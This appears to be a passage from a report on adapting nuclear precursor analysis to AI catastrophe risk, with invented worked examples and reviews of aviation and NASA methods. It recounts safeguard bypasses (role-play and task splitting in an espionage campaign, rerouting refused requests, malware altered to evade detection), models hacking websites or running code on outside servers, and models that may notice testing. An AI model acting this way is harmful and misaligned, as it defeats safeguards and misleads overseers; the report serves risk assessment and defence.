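Nobody has data linking benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so SaferAI relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgments. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part, all working on the small-firm ransomware model. For each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates.

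The experts varied in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimates are far from the group's average should usually give wide ranges, but the correlation between distance from the average and width of range was anywhere from 0.08 to 0.8, depending on the expert. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure for attackers without it, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the earlier figure.

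Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, varied much more than estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. The smaller variation in probability estimates still helps precursor calculations. Once an attack is under way, the number of attackers no longer matters, and the analyst mainly needs the probabilities of the remaining steps.

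But most of the steps in the ransomware model have high probabilities, between about 10 and 97 percent. Experts who agree on those may not agree on a step that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. Small errors can also multiply. If an analyst overestimates the probability of each of ten steps by a fifth, the product is about six times too high.

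To save time, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five different experts and produce the estimates for all nine scenarios, including the percentiles in the table. On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but some of their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase the total loss far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much.

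The simulated estimates also implied that the AI of 2025 *reduced* the expected loss in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model predicting that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and partly to its tendency to narrow skewed ranges, which lowers the average. The second cause is an artifact of the method, and a precursor calculation based on such estimates could contain similar errors.

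In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also object that using language models to estimate the risk from language models is circular. More capable systems might recognize such a task and answer strategically. They would still use the method, because few human experts know both AI and a field like biology, but only with human oversight and checks against real outcomes.

### Bayesian networks

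The January 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues proposes Bayesian networks as a way to set risk thresholds for cyber attacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. A node has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of the facts that point to it. Multiplying the right entries gives the probability of any complete outcome:

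P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

A node's "parents" are the nodes with arrows leading to it. SaferAI also draws its models as Bayesian networks, but estimates only the numbers needed to calculate the total loss. A fuller network lets an analyst enter a fact at any node and update the probabilities at all the others, including the possible causes of what happened.

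Suppose that AI writes half of all phishing emails, and that a spam filter misses 10 percent of those and 2 percent of the rest. If a phishing email gets through, the probability that AI wrote it rises from 50 percent to 83 percent. The network then updates every other node that depends on who wrote the email, such as whether the recipient believes it.

NRC analysts reason in a similar way about common-cause failure. When two AI safeguards share a weakness, analysts could do the same by drawing an arrow in the network from that weakness to each safeguard. They would still have to follow the NRC's rule and treat the barriers that held as ones that might have failed.

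Jackson and colleagues would take the probabilities from benchmarks, tests in which people deliberately attack the system, and other evaluations. They work through phishing as an example but do not propose a definitive threshold. Their proposal therefore offers the best way to enter an event into such a network, while SaferAI has published more of the numbers the network would need.

The workshop paper describes the main limits. The tables grow quickly with the number of parents. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show defenders responding to an attack and attackers then changing their methods.

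### Forecasting rare behavior from limited tests

Some steps in the model depend on how often an AI system does something dangerous, such as giving instructions for a weapon. Engineers can test this directly, much as they test pumps, but ordinary tests have too few trials to measure rare behavior. If a system behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

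*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast rare dangerous behavior from fewer tests. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has its own probability of producing the behavior. The researchers use the highest probabilities found in testing to forecast the highest probability among many more prompts. In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing the behavior, the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If the trend continued, the worst of 100,000 prompts would have a 1 in 1,000 chance.

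The method covers whole classes of behavior, whereas earlier work by Wu and Hilton forecast one specific word or word fragment in response to artificial prompts. Any such forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones, and a determined attacker will look for prompts that do not. The workshop participants were also concerned that AI systems may notice when someone is testing them. Even an accurate forecast gives the probability of only one step. It leaves out the chance that a person would act on the dangerous answer and the chance that another barrier would stop them.

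### Whether anyone can list the ways AI might fail

The workshop paper's strongest challenge concerns the list of paths. Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment. New abilities create new ways to fail, rapid progress changes the probabilities, and the outcome depends on how people use the system. Jackson and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle so many interacting variables.

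The NRC's reactor models had gaps too, such as the missing accident path created by the corroded vessel head at Davis-Besse. Its analysts could add that path once they knew about it, because the reactor's design and the end state stayed the same. An AI developer, by contrast, may replace a system before anyone has finished modeling it.

Deliberate attacks widen the gap because an attacker, unlike a pump, looks for the weakest barrier. An AI system pursuing a harmful goal might do so too. The ASP program offers little guidance on this because its screeners set aside reports about security.

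Murray and colleagues defend numerical models by arguing that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. They also note that nuclear power and aviation took decades to develop their methods. Both points support building the models, but neither shows that the models are already good enough to define precursors. The argument about unbounded failure is weaker for a narrow model, such as one of a single AI agent with known permissions on one company's network. Engineers could list most of the barriers in that setting, though the result would apply only there.

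The workshop participants suggested that many current models in effect give a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the paths to catastrophe. If an event's calculated probability is still above the threshold, and the step estimates are sound, a regulator can safely call it a precursor. If the probability is below the threshold, the regulator cannot dismiss the event, because including a missing path might have raised the probability above it. The NRC uses its models both to identify precursors and to dismiss events, and it dismisses far more events than it counts as precursors.

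The paths in a model can also depend on each other. Jackson and colleagues note that most AI risk models treat their factors as independent, although a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence by tying the steps to the same benchmark scores. Modeling the links directly takes a lot of work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

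### Checking and reviewing the models

Nobody can yet check these models against a record of catastrophes. According to the workshop paper, near misses, which might substitute for that record, are also poorly documented. Regulators therefore face a circular problem, because they need records of precursors to build a good model and a good model to define precursors numerically. The nuclear program faced a milder version of this problem, since it already had the Reactor Safety Study when it began collecting events under a verbal definition.

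Researchers can check some of the parts sooner. An uplift study compares how well two groups of people perform a task, one with access to an AI system and one without. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the matching step in a risk model. This could work for novice hackers, but Murray and colleagues point out that no one can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets.

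The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. If they all rank the same safeguard as most important, a company can act on that even when their estimates of the total loss differ widely. Agreement on rankings is not enough for a precursor threshold, because two models can rank every event identically while one puts an event's conditional probability of catastrophe above one in a million and the other puts it below.

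The existing models have had little outside review by nuclear standards. At the NRC, at least two people review every evaluation. One expert reviewed each of SaferAI's models of attacks without AI, and one expert checked all the values that the language model produced. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that showing reviewers a finished model may bias their estimates towards it.

Some workshop participants thought AI developers should produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators should then challenge them using independent information. They did not want the same organization to provide services to a developer and later audit it. They also favored sharing a model's general findings widely but giving the detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies, because a precise description of a path to catastrophe could help someone follow it. The NRC can publish detailed analyses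 of a failed generator with less concern. If a regulator kept the equivalent AI analyses confidential, it would need to give outside reviewers access so they could check why an event had fallen below the threshold.

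## Trying the calculation on an AI event

The NRC's procedure covers degraded conditions and initiating events, and an analyst can set up an AI example of each. Published AI risk models do not supply the necessary probabilities, so both examples below use invented ones. The examples can still show which inputs matter most and how wrong an input can be before an event crosses the threshold.

### A filter that was off for ten days

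Suppose an AI company runs a filter, a separate program that blocks requests for help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. An engineer discovers that the filter has been off for 10 days. The company knows of nobody who took advantage of the gap. The end state is an attack with mass casualties, and the analyst calculates how much the fault added to its probability, as the NRC does for a broken generator:

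Added risk = (serious attempts per year) × (exposure time in years) × (success probability without the filter − success probability with it)

| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year using this company's model | 0.1, or one in ten years |
| Exposure time | 10 days, or 0.027 years |
| Success probability without the filter | 0.01 |
| Success probability with the filter | 0.002 |

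The success probability with the filter is above zero because some people get past filters and others succeed without the model's help. The result is about 2.2 in 100,000, or 22 times the NRC's threshold of one in a million. With these figures, an 11-hour outage would be enough to count as a precursor.

The number of attempts is the hardest input to defend. If the analyst changes it and leaves the others alone, the result changes in proportion:

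| Serious attempts per year (invented) | Added risk | Precursor at one in a million? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.2 in ten million | No |
| 0.01 | 2.2 in a million | Yes |
| 0.1 | 2.2 in 100,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.2 in 10,000 | Yes |

The answer changes when the rate of attempts crosses about one in 220 years. We cannot tell from history whether the true rate is above or below that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noted in its February 2026 risk report that terrorists have used chemical and biological weapons only rarely and with limited casualties. It thought AI could materially increase the likelihood of such attacks but found the methods for assessing this very uncertain. It rated the overall risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", which an analyst cannot convert into attempts per year.

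The rate also depends on what counts as a serious attempt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, which found about 35 biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have had harmful uses. Counting all of them would give more than 400 attempts a year, but almost none would have the 1 percent chance of ending in a massacre that the example gives to a serious attempt. An analyst who widens the definition of an attempt therefore has to lower the success probability too.

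Subtracting one success probability from the other can increase the relative error. If the probability is 0.002 with the filter and 0.01 without it, the difference is 0.008. If the probability without the filter is instead 0.003, it is about three times smaller, but the difference is 0.001, which is eight times smaller.

### A real outage of eleven months

A similar but larger lapse occurred at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors lacked the means to stop even an unsophisticated attacker.

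Here the exposure time is known to be about 11 months. With the invented success probabilities from the first example, the outage would have added one in a million to the probability of a successful attempt even if serious attempts came through those platforms only once in 7,000 years. That increase is enough to count as a precursor, so almost any assumption about how often attackers try would make the outage one.

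Anthropic later had a model read every message people sent during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but nearly all came from the company's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

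This is good evidence about what happened, but it does little to narrow the estimate. Even if the review would have caught every serious attempt, finding none in 11 months is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about three a year. The NRC's convention also measures the protection available before anyone knew the outcome. The company's view of that protection was less reassuring, since it thought an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

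### A capable attempt caught by chance

For an initiating event, suppose a trained biologist gets past the filter and obtains real help with a weapon. An employee looking into an unpaid bill happens to read the conversation and calls the police. Nobody designed the billing department as a safeguard, so the analyst gives it no credit. Three barriers would have remained, with invented failure probabilities:

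- The company's routine review of accounts misses the user (0.3).
- Suppliers' checks on orders miss the purchase of materials (0.1).
- The police fail to learn of the plan in time (0.05).

P(catastrophe | capable attempt) = 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0015

The calculation takes the attempt as given, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often such attempts occur. The other inputs are guesses. The true probability is about 6 in 100,000 if each guess is three times too high, and about 4 in 100, more than 700 times as much, if each is three times too low.

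The three errors may not all point the same way. If the 95 percent range for each figure extends a factor of three in either direction and the errors are independent, the combined range narrows to between about 2 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. But the same experts would probably supply all three figures, and an expert who trusts institutions too much will underestimate all of them.

Even the lowest value in the wider range is far above one in a million, so with a threshold of one in a million, every capable attempt that got this far would count as a precursor. A regulator could get the same list by writing a rule that any capable attempt is a precursor. A threshold of one in a thousand, where the NRC's significant precursors begin, might separate some attempts from others, but the estimate of 1.5 in a thousand is too uncertain to show whether this attempt falls above or below it.

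### Steps without failure records

The NRC can look up how often diesel generators fail. The closest equivalent for AI is the record of cyber attacks, which is sparse. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers the country's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. If these five were a random sample, they would be compatible with any success rate from about 28 to more than 99 percent. They are probably not a random sample, because a victim has more reason to investigate a break-in than a failed attempt.

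Jackson and colleagues describe two further problems with incident records. The systems that track software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. And as AI spreads into ordinary work, researchers will find it harder to observe attacks made without it, which an analyst needs as a comparison to estimate how much the model's help adds.

Companies have far more data on how often their models misbehave in tests, but such a rate is not a probability of catastrophe. Testers may choose tasks that provoke the behavior. The rate also covers only one step on the path to harm, and an analyst would still need to know how often the same situation arises in real use. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents.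 That is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, almost the same number as the added risk from the ten-day filter outage. The two figures are not comparable, because one is the rate of intrusions per test run and the other is the probability of a massacre.

### Attackers who adapt

A filter outage can attract attackers if word of it spreads, whereas a broken generator does not make a plant more likely to lose outside power. In the ten-day example, a tenfold rise in attempts during the outage would raise the added risk from 2.2 in 100,000 to 2.2 in 10,000. Using the average rate of attempts from quieter times would therefore understate the risk.

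Attackers also find ways around barriers that work. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The company traced the request to a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to its models. It banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer then changed the software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but someone who did intend harm could use the same method.

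This kind of switching raises the total risk but lowers the risk that a filter outage adds. Suppose half of the attackers blocked by the filter can get equally good help from another company's model. The success probability with the filter on then rises from 0.002 to 0.006. The outage now adds only 1.1 in 100,000, half as much as before, because the filter was stopping fewer people. The risk in a normal year, with the filter working, has tripled from 2 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. A regulator who looked only at the added risk would see less reason to worry as the danger grew, so an AI precursor program would have to track the total as well.

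Detection rates can also go out of date because attackers adapt. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had recognized its malicious software. When one had, the agents modified the software until nothing detected it. An analyst who took a detection rate from the group's earlier attacks would overestimate how well the barrier would work against later ones.

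### One flaw in every copy

When a generator fails at one nuclear plant, the generators at other plants usually keep working. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a request that gets past the safeguards in one copy will probably work in the rest. The ten-day example includes this effect only because its attempt rate covers everyone who uses the company's model. If other firms had built products on that model and relied on the same filter, the analyst would have to add the attempts made through those products. Identical copies are also faster to repair, because the company can correct the filter for all its users at once, but it can't do this for a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

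Barriers around a model can share a flaw too. In the contractor case, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filter and the logging of flagged messages, so reviewers had nothing to review. An analyst who treated blocking and logging as independent, with an invented failure probability of 1 in 100 each, would have missed this shared cause and expected both to fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases.

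In the billing example, the shared weakness might be a good cover story. If 1 in 100 capable attackers can pass as a legitimate researcher to the company, its suppliers and the police, the probability of catastrophe rises nearly eightfold, from 0.0015 to about 0.0115. Most of that risk comes from a possibility the original multiplication left out. NRC analysts estimate such links from decades of records of equipment failures, but nobody has comparable records for cover stories.

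### Figures that expire

Reactor engineering changes slowly enough that failure rates from ten years ago are still useful. In November 2025, Anthropic considered AI's tendency to produce false results an obstacle to fully autonomous cyber attacks, because people had to check the model's output. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that, a year later, Google's analysts had found an operation that ran from finding a flaw to breaking in with no person involved at any stage. An analyst who had counted human checking as a limit on such attacks would have had to remove it from the model within a year.

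The frequency of attacks changes as quickly. In August 2026, Google counted 22 software flaws that attackers had exploited before the makers knew of them, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025.

Companies also change the barriers. After launching its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic retrained the biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests. The company checked that the new version still generally caught harmful ones, but a failure rate measured at launch would describe a filter no longer in use. An analysis that took 16 months, as the NRC's did for Sequoyah, could easily be finished after the company had replaced both the model and its safeguards. A regulator could still use the result to judge the event, but would learn little from it about the current system.

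### Tying the threshold to the number of events

Even if the probabilities were exactly right, one in a million might be the wrong threshold for AI. A million events that each have a one-in-a-million chance of leading to catastrophe would produce about one catastrophe on average. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63 percent.

The nuclear program can ignore events below its threshold because it has few of them. In 2024, 157 event reports from reactors yielded no precursor. Even at one in a million each, their probabilities would add up to only about 1.6 in 10,000 for the whole industry. There are many more AI events, although nobody has a full count. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and those are only cases that one company detected.

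The total also depends on what counts as one event. If a regulator treated each of the 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges as an event with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the sum would be an absurd 133 expected catastrophes. It makes more sense to count the outage as a single event. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) recommend grouping AI incidents that share a root cause and fall within a set time window, an idea they took from European rules that require financial firms to combine related computer failures. One of their examples is a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour, a rate at which a single weakness would produce a million images in about six days.

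Once the unit is settled, a regulator can work backward from the risk it is willing to leave unexamined:

Threshold = tolerated yearly risk from events below the threshold ÷ number of such events per year

The tolerated risk should be lower for worse outcomes. The table below uses invented limits of 1 in 10,000 a year for catastrophes that kill at least 1,000 people and 1 in a million a year for those that kill at least 100,000.

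| Events per year | Threshold for 1,000 deaths | Threshold for 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a trillion |

The top row, which has few events and the less severe of the two outcomes, gives the NRC's number. The formula is cautious because it treats every event below the threshold as if it were at the threshold. But no one could calculate a probability of one in 10 billion for an AI event when a guess about attackers can change the result a thousandfold. A regulator with that many events would have to group them first or select them by some other rule.

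For degraded conditions, a regulator could instead compare the added risk with the risk in a normal year. At a typical reactor, the NRC's threshold equals about a tenth of a year's normal risk. In the ten-day example, the normal yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.002, or 2 in 10,000, and the outage adds 11 percent of that. The number of attempts appears in both figures and cancels out:

Added risk ÷ normal yearly risk = exposure time in years × (0.01 − 0.002) ÷ 0.002

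The analyst now needs only the exposure time and the ratio between the two success probabilities. With a ratio of five to one, an outage becomes a precursor after about nine days, whether serious attempts occur once a year or once in a thousand years. Tests that compare how much help people get with and without the filter could provide some evidence about the ratio.

The attempt rate cancels out of the measure only if attackers do not respond to the outage. The measure also does not account for the size of the normal risk, so a tenth of a negligible risk and a tenth of an intolerable one would both count. A better filter makes the ratio larger, so a company with a good filter would reach the threshold sooner than one whose filter barely works. The regulator would therefore need a separate minimum standard for filters.

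### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented candidate for a real calculation is an attack that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses. They split the operation into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in.

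The campaign caused harm, so it was already an incident. It could also be a precursor to something worse, such as an attack that disables a power grid or a chemical plant. The NRC's method would need these inputs:

| Input | Public | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | One campaign against roughly 30 targets | Similar campaigns that nobody detected |
| Exposure time | About ten days to investigate and ban accounts | When the campaign began |
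| Failure of the model's safeguards | Role-play and small tasks got past them | How often such methods work |
| Success against targets | "A handful" of confirmed intrusions | The exact number, and why the other attempts failed |
| Remaining barriers | Human approval at the main steps | The defenses left inside each breached network, and how often they fail |
| Worse outcome | Targets included chemical manufacturers and government agencies | Whether the attackers could have caused physical damage, or wanted to |

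The public inputs mostly describe what happened. An analyst would have to guess the missing ones, which are needed to estimate how much worse it could have been. If the attackers had a 1-in-10 chance of being able to cause a disaster from inside one of the networks, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of choosing to, the conditional probability of disaster would be 1 in 10,000. If those chances were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, it would be 1 in 100 million. All four input figures are invented, but the public record doesn't rule out either pair.

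Anthropic could publish the start date and the number of intrusions, and the victims could tell a regulator which defenses had held, but the attackers' intentions would remain unknown. Espionage groups usually want to stay hidden, so destruction is probably unlikely, but that isn't enough to estimate its probability. Anthropic also doesn't know what attackers did with other companies' models. In September 2026 it reported that the campaign's methods had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, so an attempt rate from 2025 would already be too low.

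The calculation would need different inputs for an event without attackers. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents run by OpenAI executed their own code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Instead of counting attempts, an analyst would have to count how often developers run such agents with enough access to break out. The analyst would also have to estimate what the agents would do next, rather than what attackers intended.

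## Ranking near-accidents without a full risk model

An analyst who cannot calculate how likely an event was to end in disaster may still be able to judge that it came closer than another event. European aviation authorities do this by counting the barriers that remained when the danger passed. NASA engineers grade faults in group discussion. The British railway gives each type of fault a weight and tracks the weighted total over time, though it takes the weights from a risk model.

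### Barrier scoring in European aviation

Since January 2023, national aviation authorities in the EU have had to score event reports with the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the method. The score rates what an event might have led to rather than how it ended. It consists of a letter for the severity of the possible accident and a number for how close the event came to it.

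To find the letter, the analyst decides which of ten types of accident the event could have become, such as a collision in the air or on the runway. The size of the aircraft and the area below it determine the possible number of deaths. For most types, more than 100 possible deaths means an X, the highest letter. Smaller accidents get S, M, I or E, and A means that no accident was likely.

The regulation is somewhat unclear about which accident to pick. One article specifies the "worst likely" outcome, while the annex specifies the "most likely" type of accident. An airliner that lands too fast will most likely run off the end of the runway, but it could also go out of control and crash. Running off the runway can score no higher than S, while the crash can score X.

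To find the number, the analyst goes through eight barriers in a fixed order:

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| Design and maintenance of aircraft and equipment | 5 |
| Planning before the flight | 2 |
| Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| People noticing the danger and acting | 2 |
| Warning systems | 3 |
| Late recovery | 1 |
| Protections, including "providence" | 1 |
| Low energy (only for types such as ground damage) | 1 |

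The analyst adds up the weights of the barrier that stopped the event and any later barriers that would still have been available. Earlier barriers don't count, because the event had already got past them. A sum of zero gives the number 0, which means the accident happened. Every two points of weight raise the number by one, up to 9, so a low number means a close call.

Suppose an airliner with 180 people on board starts its takeoff while another aircraft is crossing the runway. The possible accident is a runway collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The number depends on what prevented the collision:

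| Invented case | Weights counted | Score | Color | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stops the takeoff; runway alarm working | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | Yellow | 100 |
| Controller stops the takeoff; runway alarm broken | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | X2 | Red | 10,000 |
| Controller and alarm fail; crew brakes at the last moment | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |
| Nobody reacts; the aircraft miss by chance | 1 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |

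The first two cases differ only in whether the alarm worked, but the second scores a hundred times as high. An analyst who knows nothing about the alarm may assume that it worked and give it full weight, or that it failed and give it none. Readers can't tell from the final score that the analyst was guessing.

The last two cases get the same score because luck has the same weight as a crew's emergency braking. Pelchen-Medwed (2023), in *European Risk Classification Sheme*, a presentation for the EU's aviation safety agency, says that one barrier may remain after a serious incident and that it is "sometimes luck". The invented case of the biologist caught through an unpaid bill used a stricter convention that gave luck no credit.

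### Reading the score as a probability

The regulation calls the number from 0 to 9 a probability, but it does not explain where the weights come from. The numerical values imply a failure rate for each weight, because they fall by a factor of ten with each step, and a step is two points of weight. A barrier with a weight of 2 therefore works as if it failed once in 10 attempts, one with a weight of 3 as if it failed once in about 32, and one with a weight of 5 as if it failed once in about 316. An X4 event has one ten-thousandth of the value of the accident.

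If those values were real probabilities, a near-accident involving a large airliner would be rated red when the chance of disaster was about 1 in 100 or more, and green when it was about 1 in 100,000 or less. The NRC's threshold of one in a million would fall at X6, well within the green range. But the regulation cites no failure records, so these figures are only as reliable as the judgment used to set the weights.

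Like a conditional probability, the score starts from what happened and measures the protection that was left. Adding weights on this scale is equivalent to multiplying failure probabilities. But the weights are the same at every airport, however good its controllers or alarms. Adding them also treats the barriers as independent, whereas NRC analysts raise the failure probability of a second generator when the first has failed. The scheme also leaves out exposure time, so the score for a broken alarm is the same whether it was out for an hour or three months.

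Authorities can add up the numerical values to compare areas of risk, much as the NRC does with its precursors. Because one X1 counts as much as a thousand X4s, a few close calls will dominate the total, and misjudging a single barrier in one of them can outweigh hundreds of correctly scored minor events.

To copy the scheme, an AI regulator would need a list of accident types and one ordered list of barriers that fits every developer. Developers would have to know which barrier stopped each event and whether the later ones were working at the time. The regulator would also need higher severity levels, because the aviation scale stops at "more than 100" deaths.

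The weights for AI barriers would be guesses at first, but they would still narrow disagreements. Two reviewers who disagreed about whether a disaster was "plausible" could instead check whether the account review was running that day. The scheme works less well for attackers, because a filter would keep its weight even after many people had learned to get around it, and an attacker who finds another route can skip several barriers at once.

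### NASA's search for faults that the model missed

NASA had a risk model of the Space Shuttle, but it used its engineers' judgment to look for dangers that the model left out or underestimated. The *Accident Precursor Analysis Handbook* (NASA, 2011) points out that the faults behind the loss of Challenger and Columbia had appeared on earlier flights, but NASA's procedures at the time had not shown how dangerous they were. In 2007 the agency formed a team to develop a better process, starting from the NRC's program.

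The handbook starts from anomalies, unexpected or unwanted behavior that may have done no harm. An anomaly is a potential precursor if it signals "the potential for more severe consequences that may occur in the future" through a failure mechanism that engineers can already detect. Severe consequences usually mean the loss of the crew, the vehicle, the mission or its scientific results, and each NASA program sets its own list. The definition has no probability threshold, and it concerns what could happen in the future, whereas the NRC calculates how close a past event came to core damage. An anomaly that came nowhere near causing an accident can therefore count if the same mechanism could do worse on another flight.

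*Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen and colleagues, describes three trials between November 2007 and April 2009, in which teams assessed more than 150 shuttle anomalies. Each team had specialists in the affected equipment, risk analysts and a facilitator. The teams first used written rules to discard anomalies. For example, they could discard a fault in one of several redundant parts only if it could not spread to other equipment and the backups were unlikely to fail for the same reason. They could discard a faulty sensor if nobody used it for warnings or in-flight decisions and no automatic control depended on it.

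For each remaining anomaly, the team identified the mechanism and named a "failure condition of concern", such as a tank losing pressure faster than a stated rate. The team then made two judgments:

- how likely the mechanism was to produce that failure
- how likely the failure was to have a severe consequence

These correspond to the two factors in a conditional probability:

P(severe consequence | mechanism) = P(failure | mechanism) × P(severe consequence | failure)

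The NASA teams used qualitative ratings instead of numbers and combined them into an index. They also rated the quality of the evidence for each judgment. Anomalies with a high index went on to risk modeling, while engineers watched the less serious ones as a group for trends. An anomaly could also go on to further analysis if the evidence was weak. The nuclear program had no such provision for the events it set aside.

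Under rules that came out of the trials, a team needed at least two types of evidence to rate something as "unlikely". It could cite past flights to show that a failure could happen, but not to show that it couldn't. Maggio and colleagues wanted to keep engineers from treating a fault as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Leveson and Katz (2004) had criticized this habit in *White Paper on Definitions for and Approach to Anomaly Handling*. Some organizations' definitions let engineers label an anomaly "in family" once someone had accepted it, even if nobody had found its cause. Their main example was the foam that had come off the shuttle's fuel tank throughout the program before a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia.

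In a few cases, participants in the trials argued that a failure must be minor because nobody had written a hazard analysis of it. Maggio and colleagues rejected this because the missing analysis could just as well mean that nobody had appreciated the danger.

### Looking for the same mechanism elsewhere

The most distinctive step in the NASA process is generalization. Once the team knows why something failed, it considers where else the same mechanism could operate and how much more serious the consequences could be. If a seal cracks in a minor valve, the team looks for the same seal in critical valves. Maggio and colleagues found that this step would be almost pure speculation without a known mechanism, and a lack of information about mechanisms hampered all three trials.

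The team can then compare the result with the risk model. *An Accident Precursor Analysis Process Tailored for NASA Space Systems* (Groen, Stamatelatos and colleagues, 2010) treats a mismatch between the model and the real system as the leading sign of an underappreciated risk. In the first trial, the team made this comparison for one anomaly and found that the shuttle's risk model did not include the accident that the anomaly suggested could happen. The modelers had considered that accident but left it out as too improbable, and the team recommended that they reconsider. The corroded reactor head at Davis-Besse exposed the same kind of gap, but the NASA team found theirs through a minor fault.

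The process can be quick. In the third trial, screening rules eliminated 70 percent of the anomalies, and the team sent only 5 percent of the rest for risk modeling, down from 20 percent in the first two trials. The rate fell partly because astronauts could by then inspect and repair the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so the team put many cases of heat shield damage on the watch list instead of modeling them. Maggio and colleagues were uneasy about how much credit to give a remedy that was not yet fully proven. An AI company with a newly patched safeguard would face the same problem.

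*Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes a simpler system. Engineers rate each failure's potential effect, ignoring any backups, and how sure they are of its cause and remedy. A report gets a "red flag" if the potential effect is significant or major and the remedy is uncertain. An AI developer could adopt this rule with very little preparation, but it measures the doubt that remains after a failure rather than how close the failure came to disaster.

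To follow the full NASA process, the developer would need logs good enough to explain what went wrong, people who know the system well, and a list of the outcomes it wants to prevent. Some AI failures have a clear mechanism. In the contractor chats, one setting had switched off both the bioweapon filter and the logging, so a NASA-style team would have looked for other places that used it. The company's later search for misuse would not have been enough to rate harm as unlikely, because it was only one type of evidence and came from past experience. But when a language model does something dangerous for reasons that are hard to trace in its training, engineers may be unable to identify a mechanism, which would leave them little to generalize from.

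### The British railway's weighted count

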